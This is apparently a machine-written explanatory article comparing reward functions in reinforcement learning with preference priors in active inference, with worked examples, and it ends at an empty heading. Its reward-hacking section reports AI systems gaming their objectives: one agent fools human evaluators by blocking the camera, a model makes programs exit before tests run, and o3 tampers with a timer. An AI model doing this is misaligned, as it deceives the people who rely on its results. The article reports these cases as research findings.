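# Hand-written rewards and self-supervised goals: reinforcement learning compared with active inference

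## Agents, rewards, generative models and free energy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. People usually write the rule that assigns those rewards. Active inference is a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience and that engineers now also use to build artificial agents. In its pure form it has no separate reward. The agent has a model of its surroundings that assigns high probability to some outcomes, and it acts to bring those outcomes about. The two approaches address the same kind of decision problem and now share many techniques, including neural networks that learn to predict the next camera image, but they differ in how a person states the goal.

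### A partially observed decision problem

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cup from a table onto a shelf, with one camera as its only sensor. The *state* of the environment consists of the angles of the arm's joints, the cup's position and weight, and whether the gripper is holding the cup. The state is hidden because the agent receives only an image, its *observation*, which cannot show the cup's weight and may not show the cup if the gripper blocks the view. The agent's *actions* are motor commands. Each action changes the state, but partly by chance, since the same command may grip the cup on one attempt and let it slip on the next. The *transitions* are the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action.

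Researchers call this setting a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021), in *Contrastive Active Inference*, define the problem with six items: the states, the actions, the transitions, the possible observations, the probability of each observation in each state, and a discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. A reinforcement learning agent also has a seventh item, a reward function. The arm, the cup and the camera are the same for both kinds of agent.

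One image can fit many states, so an agent that reacted only to the latest image would often make mistakes. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could come from several places, each requiring a different move. Ideally, the agent would maintain a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has seen and done, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Belief states can be computed exactly only for small problems, so many practical agents instead feed their history into a recurrent neural network and use its internal memory in place of the belief state. This often works, but the network keeps no explicit measure of its own uncertainty, so such an agent will not typically plan to gather information, for instance by moving the gripper aside to see the cup.

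### Rewards, returns and discounting

A reward function is a rule that gives the agent a number for each state, action or observation, and training pushes the agent to maximise the sum of those numbers over time. In most formulations later rewards count for less. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its *return* is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that chooses actions from what the agent has observed, and the value of a policy is the return it earns on average.

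A three-step example shows how the discount factor γ can change which policy is best. The arm receives a reward of 1 when the cup reaches the shelf and a penalty of 0.3 if the coffee spills. A slow policy delivers the cup at the third step, for rewards of 0, 0 and 1. A fast policy delivers it at the second step, but sets it down so hard that half the time the coffee spills one step later. With γ = 0.9, the slow policy has a value of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The fast policy has a value of 0.9 × 1 minus half of 0.9² × 0.3, or about 0.78, so the slow policy is better. With γ = 0.5, the values are 0.25 and about 0.46, and the fast policy is better. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the discount factor is as much a part of specifying the goal as the spill penalty is.

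Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Murphy's overview also describes the agent as behaving as though the task had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. For an arm that acts every tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds.

### Learning with and without a model

At the start of training, the agent doesn't know the transitions and usually doesn't know which situations bring reward. *Model-free* methods do not learn the transitions. Some estimate the return that each action will bring in each situation, and after every step they move that estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the situation that followed. Others adjust the policy directly to raise the return. Both can need an enormous number of attempts, which is tolerable in a video game but expensive on a physical robot arm. *Model-based*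 methods first learn to predict what follows from actions, then use the predictions to find a good policy. The learned predictor, usually a neural network, is called a *world model*.

The best-known model-based agents with camera input belong to the Dreamer family, which Mazzaglia and colleagues also used as their reinforcement learning baseline. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first version, which learned 20 control tasks from images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third. One network compresses each image into a compact code, and a recurrent network predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. Other networks reconstruct the image from the code and predict the reward. Starting from situations in its stored experience, the agent runs the world model forward for up to 16 steps without generating images.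 A "critic" network estimates the return from each imagined state, including rewards beyond the sixteenth step, and an "actor" network shifts towards actions that did better than the critic estimated. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without searching over alternatives. With one set of settings, the agent outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

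According to *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026), such practice in imagination has since become the standard in model-based reinforcement learning. It reduces the need for real experience but still requires a reward function, because the reward predictor learns from rewards that somebody has already defined. The same is true of Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained to obtain Minecraft diamonds from recorded play alone (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4's world model can learn from unlabelled video, but improving its policy requires a reward model fitted to rewards in the recordings.

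### Surprisal, divergence and free energy

An active inference agent also needs a world model, in the form of a *generative model*. This is a probability model of how hidden states change under the agent's actions and how they produce what it observes. For the arm, the model assigns a probability to each next position of the cup given the last position and the motor command, and a probability to each image given the position. The model therefore provides a measure of how well an observation fits it.

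The *surprisal* of an observation o is −ln p(o), measured in nats, where p(o) is the probability the model assigns to o. An image with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. An elephant in an office, the example in *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, would have a very high surprisal. Low surprisal over a long run of observations indicates a good model, which is why statisticians call p(o) the *model evidence*.

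Computing p(o) is difficult because the agent would have to add up the probability of the image under every possible state of the world, a sum that Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls "obviously intractable". Without p(o), the agent cannot use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact belief about the hidden state. It therefore uses an approximate belief q(s) and measures how far it is from the exact one.

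The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For two distributions q and p over the same states,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, the divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.37 nats, but the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.51 nats.

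*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) derives free energy from the fact that this divergence cannot be negative. Take the divergence of q(s) from the exact belief p(s | o), and use Bayes' rule to replace p(s | o) with p(o, s) / p(o). The unknown p(o) then separates out as a term of its own. What remains is the *variational free energy*,

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = −ln p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o))

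where E_q stands for an average over the states, weighted by q. Since the last term is at least zero, F can never be lower than the surprisal. And F contains only q and the generative model, both of which the agent has. Rearranging the same quantity gives the form that researchers use most:

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

The first part is *complexity*, which measures how far the agent's belief has moved from what it expected before the observation. The second part is *accuracy*, the average log-probability of the observation under the new belief. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) interprets the complexity term as a penalty for discarding what the model had already learned. A low free energy therefore requires an explanation that fits the image without departing from prior expectations more than the image warrants.

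An example with two states illustrates the bound. The cup is either in the gripper or not, and before looking, the agent assigns each state a probability of 0.5. The camera then records a patch of red between the gripper's fingers. The model assigns this image a probability of 0.8 if the gripper holds the cup and 0.2 if it does not. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprisal is 0.693 nats, and the exact belief that the gripper holds the cup is 0.8. The table compares that belief with two worse ones.

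| Belief that the gripper holds the cup | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ignores the image) | 0.000 | −0.916 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| 0.80 (exact) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.637 | −0.237 | 0.874 | 0.181 |

An agent that ignores the image has zero complexity but explains the image badly. The overconfident agent explains it best, but the added complexity outweighs the gain in accuracy. Only the exact belief brings free energy down to the surprisal. The agent could compute that belief directly with two states but not with camera images, where it can instead adjust q step by step until F stops falling. Adjusting the belief is inference about the present state, while adjusting the generative model's parameters to lower the same quantity is learning. Both are self-supervised, since the training signal comes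 from the agent's own data.

Free energy is also used outside active inference. Machine learning researchers call −F the evidence lower bound and maximise it to train variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small code and then reconstruct the image from that code. Dreamer trains its world model on a similar objective. Its loss is a sum, with hand-set weights, of the image reconstruction error, a divergence between the code inferred from the image and the code predicted beforehand, and a term for predicting rewards. A reinforcement learning agent and an active inference agent can therefore learn almost the same model of the table and the cup.

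### The origin of active inference

The term "free energy" comes from physics, where it means the energy that a system has available for work. Kenny recounts that the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who gave his name to this quantity, also proposed that perception is unconscious inference. Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators later recognised that approximate Bayesian inference optimises a quantity of the same mathematical form. The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea from perception to action. His *free-energy principle*, about twenty years old, starts from the observation that a living thing survives only while it stays within a narrow range of states, as a fish must stay in water. It must therefore keep its sensations unsurprising on average. It can revise its beliefs, or it can act on the world until its sensations match its predictions. Active inference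 combines the two. Kenny argues that an engineer can adopt this account of action as prediction without accepting the wider principle.

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) used the idea to challenge reinforcement learning directly. They proposed specifying good behaviour with a probability distribution over desired states, without a reward or value function, and tested the proposal on the mountain-car problem. In this problem, a car must park near the top of a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. The researchers first built a training environment with added forces, which they tuned by numerical optimisation until the car came to rest around the parking spot. The agent went through 16 short trials in this environment with its controls switched off, and learned to expect the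 motion it observed. The researchers then removed the added forces and switched the controls on. The agent acted only to cancel the difference between its predicted and sensed motion, and in doing so it backed away from the goal, gathered speed and parked. It did so even when the researchers added an unexpected "wind".

The result is striking as a proof of concept, which is how the paper presents it, but it depended heavily on the experimenters. They gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to learn the parameters. More importantly, the hard part of the mountain-car problem is discovering that the car must first drive away from its goal, and the experimenters had already solved that by optimising the training environment before the agent was trained. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that such an environment encodes an implicit cost function. Later active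 inference agents mostly do without this kind of training environment and compare plans by their expected free energy, a score that includes how well the predicted outcomes match a preference prior.

The objection that Friston and colleagues report hearing most often is that an agent that avoids surprise should close its eyes and stay in a dark room. They answer that this works only for a while, since dehydration and low blood sugar are surprising too. The answer is sound for an animal. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, a companion paper from 2011, states that surprise "does not have to be learned because it defines the agent". But a robot arm has no evolutionary history that would make a cup on the shelf more probable to it than a cup on the floor. In reinforcement learning, a person supplies this preference by writing a reward function, at the risk that the agent scores well on the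 rule but misses its purpose. *What is value*, from 2012, shows how prior beliefs can replace such cost functions. This leaves the question of what makes the cup on the shelf a goal for each kind of agent, and who has to specify that goal.

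## Goals written as reward functions

Mazzaglia and colleagues object to reward functions because people typically have to design a new one for each domain and task, and because a faulty one can lead to unexpected behaviour in the real world. The strength of this objection depends on what writing a reward involves and how often people get it wrong.

### Events, weights and density

A designer first chooses what the reward function will measure. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car. If the designer leaves one of these out, the agent will sacrifice it to improve any that are included. The designer then gives each one a weight, which determines how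 many minutes of delay are as bad as one scratched bumper. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators would probably choose different weights.

Rewards also differ in how often they change. A *sparse* reward changes only at or near the goal, for example from 0 to 1 when the task is complete. To write one, the designer only has to recognise success or failure. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998), the physicist Jette Randløv describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle from only a penalty for falling over. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Such learning is slow, but Randløv points out that the trainer does not need to know how to ride a bicycle and could even set a task that no human knows how to solve.

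An agent learning to ride a bicycle falls early and often, so it soon has penalties to learn from, but an agent almost never stacks one brick on another by accident. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, gave a simulated robot arm a reward of 1 when one Lego brick sat on top of another and 0 otherwise, and the arm never learned the task. They then tried *dense* rewards, which the agent also earns for getting closer to the goal. The arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for lifting the brick at least 3 centimetres and 1 for completing the stack. Adding the reward for lifting let the arm slowly learn to grasp. A reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still only learned to grasp. It learned the whole task only when the researchers also added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers neared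 the brick and as the held brick neared its place on the stack.

Every added term requires knowledge that the sparse reward did not. The designer has to know the order of the steps, and the reward has to include the position of the bricks, which a real robot needs extra sensors to measure. Popov and colleagues also trained the arm with the sparse reward alone. They started it at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so that some attempts began close to success. The arm learned to stack in less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. But the method needs a demonstrator or a working controller, so the human contribution moves from the reward to the training set-up.

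### Shaping, and why the bicycle went in circles

Adding intermediate rewards, known as *reward shaping*, can change which behaviour is best. In the standard example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

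A set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a small example. The bicycle moves along a line of four positions, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each step between positions loses 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. A straight ride from the first position scores −3 + 100 = 97. If the designer adds 3 points for each step between positions toward the goal, the straight ride scores 106. However, a step back followed by a step forward, which previously lost 2 points, now earns −1 + 2 = 1. The bicycle can repeat that pair of steps forever, so it can always score more by never reaching the goal, however large the finite reward for arriving.

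Discounting can hide this fault. With γ = 0.99, the straight ride is worth about 103 and endless shuttling only about 51. With γ = 0.999, the straight ride is worth about 106 and endless shuttling about 501. A designer could test the reward at γ = 0.99 and run into the problem only at γ = 0.999.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

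F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3 points, but a step back now loses 3.

| Reward | Straight ride from the first position | One step back and one forward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | −2 |
| 3 points for each step towards the goal | 106 | +1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 106 | −2 |

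When γ = 1, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero, because each potential is added once and subtracted once. Riding in circles therefore earns the bicycle only the penalty for each step. When γ is below 1, the discounted shaping rewards over an endless run cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Shaping thus changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

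The theorem states that a policy is optimal with potential-based shaping exactly when it is optimal without it. Klassen adds that the same holds for near-optimal policies, which matters because training seldom finds the optimum. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the full set of reward changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

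Potential-based shaping cannot fix a wrong reward, since the theorem only guarantees that policies optimal under the original reward remain optimal. It also doesn't guarantee faster learning, which depends on the choice of potential. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task, so in practice people guess. For a grid world in which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct, whereas an ordinary shaping reward is a permanent part of the goal. Even so, according to *Benchmarking Potential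 Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used ordinary shaping, which lacks the guarantee.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, occurs when an agent scores highly on the reward as written but fails at what the designer wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. They had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

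In one version of Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking task, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm flipped the brick over so that this face pointed upwards. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace the boat's behaviour to bad shaping, since the targets were meant as hints on the way to the finish. The designers of the brick-stacking reward had instead misdescribed the outcome itself. A fuller description would also require the top face to be above the bottom one and the red brick to be lined up with the blue, conditions that are easy to forget. In another version, the arm did not stack the bricks at all. It earned the grasping reward for as long as it held the brick, and stacking meant losing that reward before the stacking reward arrived.

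Krakovna and colleagues collected about 60 such cases. A collection of striking failures shows that they happen, but not how often competent people write a bad reward. Two studies come closer to measuring that.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. More than half of them (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

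One participant ranked the four situations by how good they seemed. Being hungry and thirsty got −1, hungry but not thirsty 0.3, thirsty but not hungry −0.35, and neither 1. The ranking is sensible, but the agent maximizes its total reward over time, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. It collects 0.3 at nearly every step there, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and getting −1 per step. Most participants (83%) judged situations one by one like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) also shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one.

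Booth and colleagues found a second problem when they tested 5,196 rewards on the same task. How well a reward worked with γ = 0.99 was almost unrelated to how well it worked with γ = 0.8 (rank correlation 0.07). A reward tuned by trial and error may therefore suit one algorithm and its settings but fail with another. The study used a single toy task, and seven of the participants were undergraduates, so its percentages are not estimates of error rates in industry. However, the reward in this task had only four numbers, which ought to make it easier to get right than a reward for a car.

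Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and judged that at least 13 used shaping, such as a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane. They examined ten of these papers closely and could calculate scores for nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. They also calculated, for each reward, how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher on average. If a completed trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −90, driving scores higher only when more than nine trips in ten succeed, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. By this measure, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

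The calculation calls for some caution because it leaves out discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training, and because one of the nine was written for a racing game. A designer might also keep the crash penalty low on purpose, since an unskilled agent facing a heavy penalty may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that this justifies raising the penalty gradually during training, but not leaving it low in the statement of the task.

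These errors still matter as algorithms improve, because a stronger agent may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds at which behaviour changes abruptly and the true reward drops sharply. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if raising the score on one can never lower the score on the other. It proves that when the agent may choose from all policies, including random ones, this holds only if one of the rewards is constant, and so useless. No imperfect proxy is therefore safe against every policy, though designers can get around the result by restricting the set of policies.

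Researchers have since measured how often language models exploit their rewards. Developers train these models on programming tasks in which automatic tests decide the reward, a sparse signal that looks hard to get wrong. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, describe an OpenAI model that learned during such training to make programs exit before the tests ran, which counted as a pass. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the scoring code. In one run it was supposed to speed up a program and tampered with the timer instead. Newer models have since replaced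 the ones measured. The agents in the boat and brick examples could only find unexpected ways to score, but a language model with access to its own test can change how the test measures success, so even a correctly stated sparse reward needs protection.

### What a reward cannot express

In the cases so far, the designer could in principle have written a better reward. For some tasks, no reward in the standard form will work. The standard form is a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, and not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of the paths that an agent might take. It proves that, for each of the three, some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them.

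A cleaning robot can illustrate one of their counterexamples. The robot alternates between two rooms, and in each it can go round clockwise or anticlockwise. Its owner wants it to go clockwise in one room and anticlockwise in the other, and doesn't mind which is which. Write V(C, A) for the value of going clockwise in the first room and anticlockwise in the second, and similarly for the other policies. Each value is the sum of what the robot earns in the two rooms, so

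V(C, A) + V(A, C) = V(C, C) + V(A, A)

The owner needs both values on the left to be higher than both on the right, and the equation rules that out. Whatever the numbers, some unacceptable policy will score at least as well as an acceptable one. The problem disappears if the state includes the direction the robot took in the last room. The limit therefore applies to a reward over a fixed description of the state, and a designer can often avoid it by giving the agent a memory, although this makes the learning problem larger.

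The other type of counterexample, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, is less troubling. It requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, where no reward can make a difference. For small problems, designers can use an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

How serious the limits are depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, provided that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. They argue that this is too weak a test. Training usually stops at an imperfect policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. By that standard they identify three large groups of tasks that mostly cannot be expressed:

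- **Several objectives.** A single reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. It cannot, except in degenerate cases, express "safety first, and speed only to break ties".
- **Aversion to risk.** A designer may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An agent that maximises the average return will take the gamble, which is worth 5.5, and no rewriting of the reward gives a general preference for the safe option.
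- **Abilities.** "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, and a reward normally scores only what it does.

Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms that use several rewards or a different objective for such tasks. These algorithms are still reinforcement learning, but they don't express the goal as a single reward summed over time.

### Rewards that people do not write by hand

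Because rewards are hard to design, researchers in reinforcement learning have had agents learn them. In one approach, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict which they prefer. The agent then trains on the network's predictions. No one has to write a formula for the reward, which helps because judging whether a robot arm has grasped a ball is often easier than defining a grasp. But people still have to judge the clips, and an agent can exploit their mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which made the human evaluator think it was grasping the object.

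The learned reward can also go wrong when the judges make no mistakes. It is accurate for the kind of behaviour in its training data, but optimisation pushes the agent towards behaviour outside that data. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and Abate, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy in the worst case. But an error that looks low on the available data may not be low enough, and the resulting policy can then be far from the best. Developers can collect new judgements as the agent changes, but the human work then continues during training.

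A person can also demonstrate the task instead of judging the agent's behavior. The agent can copy the person directly, or infer a reward that would explain the person's actions. Clark and Amodei suggested using demonstrations for the boat, since nearly all human players try to finish the race. Someone must be able to achieve the goal, though nobody has to state it, so this approach loses the advantage that Randløv saw in the sparse penalty. The inferred reward is also ambiguous, because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and perfect demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. A more modest proposal, inverse reward design, keeps the handwritten reward and treats it as evidence of what the designer meant. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this proposal, because many participants' rewards were right for the easy layouts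 and wrong for the others.

Language models can now also write the reward. *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a task description in English. GPT-4 wrote a batch of candidate reward programs, and a separate agent trained on each. The system then picked the candidate whose agent scored best on a measure of success and returned its training statistics to GPT-4, which wrote an improved batch. The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks.

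Eureka automates the choice of terms and the tuning of weights, which took up most of the hour for Booth and colleagues' participants. But a person still supplies the measure of success, and if that measure has a loophole, the search will favour rewards that exploit it. Eureka also selects rewards by how well one algorithm learns from them, so it may overfit to that algorithm, as human designers do. Its successor *DrEureka* (2024) extended the method to real robots, including a four-legged one that balanced on a yoga ball. The language model also chose how much to vary the simulated physics, which engineers usually do by hand. The prompt had to include explicit safety instructions, because a reward that produces fast running in simulation can require movements that are unsafe for a real robot.

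## Goals written as preferred outcomes in a generative model

To get the cup onto the shelf, the designer of an active inference agent lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability, for example 0.9 for the cup on the shelf, 0.09 for the cup still on the table and 0.01 for a broken cup. These probabilities represent the designer's preferences rather than a forecast, and the agent looks for actions that bring its actual forecast close to them.

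### The preference prior

The *preference prior*, written p̃(o), is a probability distribution over outcomes o that gives more preferred outcomes higher probability. The cost of an outcome is −ln p̃(o), the same formula as surprisal, so the cost is 0.11 nats for the shelf, 2.41 for the table and 4.61 for the broken cup. Apart from its sign, this cost works much like a reward. But the probabilities must sum to 1, so the designer cannot raise one without lowering another, and an outcome with probability zero has an infinite cost.

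A designer can set preferences over observations or hidden states, and for every step or only the last. In a maze task, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) gave the agent a preference for its final position and none for the steps in between. The designer has less choice when the agent learns its hidden states from data. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) put preferences only on observations, because the coordinates of a learned state have no fixed meaning.

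Mazzaglia and colleagues describe active inference agents as acting to fulfil their "optimistic predictions". The optimism comes from combining the preference prior with the rest of the generative model. Multiplying p̃(o) by the probability of each state given that outcome produces a biased model, p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) p(s | o), in which the cup ends up on the shelf nine times in ten. That probability is far too high for an arm that has not moved yet, but the agent can make the prediction come true by acting. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) describe the agent as assuming that it has reached its goals and inferring which actions would most probably have led there.

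The agent also needs an unbiased forecast for each plan to tell good plans from bad ones. An agent with only the biased model would presumably misjudge its present situation too, and see the cup on the shelf because it wants the cup there. Millidge and colleagues suggest keeping the learned model unchanged and biasing a temporary copy.

### From free energy to expected free energy

The variational free energy of an observation is F = E_q(s)[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]. To score a plan π, the agent changes this formula in three ways. The observation has not arrived yet, so the agent averages over the states and observations that it predicts under the plan, q(o, s | π). The biased model p̃(o, s) replaces p(o, s), which is how the goal enters. And q(s) becomes q(s | π), the forecast of the state *before* the observation. For one future step, the result is the *expected free energy*, or EFE:

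G(π) = E_q(o,s|π)[ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

A longer plan's score is the sum over its steps, and lower is better. If the agent's belief after each observation is the exact Bayesian one, p̃(o, s) equals p̃(o) q(s | o, π), and the formula splits into two parts:

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π)]

The first part is the expected negative log preference, or preference cost for short. The second subtracts the *information gain*, which is the average divergence of the belief after the observation from the belief before it. A plan can therefore score well by leading to preferred outcomes, giving the agent information about the hidden state, or both.

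Many agents turn each plan's score G into a probability proportional to exp(−G). *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) also subtracts the free energy of the observations so far in the exponent, so a plan is more probable if it fits what the agent has already seen.

### A choice between two boxes

Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes and assigns a preference of 0.7 to finding a prize and 0.3 to finding none. The agent knows that box 1 contains a prize with probability 0.6. Box 2 either always contains a prize or never does, and the agent considers these two possibilities equally likely.

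The preference term for box 1 is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats. For box 2 it is −0.5 ln 0.7 − 0.5 ln 0.3 = 0.780 nats, which is worse. The agent learns nothing about the hidden state by opening box 1, since it already knows the odds. By opening box 2, it learns which of two equally likely states is true, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The EFE of box 2 is therefore 0.780 − 0.693 = 0.087, below the 0.696 of box 1, so the agent opens box 2. Without the information term, it would open box 1. An agent that picks its plan at random, with probability proportional to exp(−G), would open box 2 about 65% of the time.

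Whether this is a good decision depends on how many turns the agent gets. With only one turn, box 1 wins more prizes on average (0.6 against 0.5), and the knowledge about box 2 is useless. With two turns, opening box 2 first is better. Half the time it contains a prize, and the agent opens it again for a second one. Otherwise the agent switches to box 1. This wins 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 prizes on average, against 1.2 for opening box 1 twice. A one-step EFE has the same value in both games, because it counts information whether or not the agent will have a chance to use it.

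### Risk and ambiguity

The same score has another common form. The *entropy* H of a distribution is its average surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. Substituting this into G gives

G(π) = KL(q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)) + E_q(s|π)[H(p(o | s))]

The divergence is called *risk* and measures how far the forecast outcomes are from the preferred ones. The other term, *ambiguity*, measures how unpredictable the observations are even when the state is known.

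| | Preference cost | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | EFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.696 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| Box 2 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.087 |

Box 1 has almost no risk, because its outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are close to the preferred 0.7 and 0.3. Its high EFE comes almost entirely from ambiguity, since the outcome would still be random even if the agent knew everything about the box.

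These two forms always agree if the agent updates its beliefs exactly. They can differ from a third form, in which the designer states preferences over hidden states and the risk is KL(q(s | π) ‖ p̃(s)). *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) derives risk over states plus ambiguity as an upper bound on the EFE, assuming that the forecast and the target have the same probabilities of observations given states. The gap is the average divergence between two beliefs about the state after the observation, one from the forecast and one from the target. It is zero if the observation reveals the state completely. Millidge and colleagues use one belief for both in their derivation, which amounts to assuming that the gap is zero, and they call the forms mathematically equivalent.

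The gap matters when the sensors are poor. Suppose something covers the arm's camera, so every state produces the same black image, and the designer's preferences are 0.9 for the cup on the shelf and 0.1 for the cup on the floor. A plan that succeeds half the time has a risk over states of 0.51 nats. Its risk over images is zero, because the agent expects only the black image and the preferred states would also produce only that image.

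### Learning about the model itself

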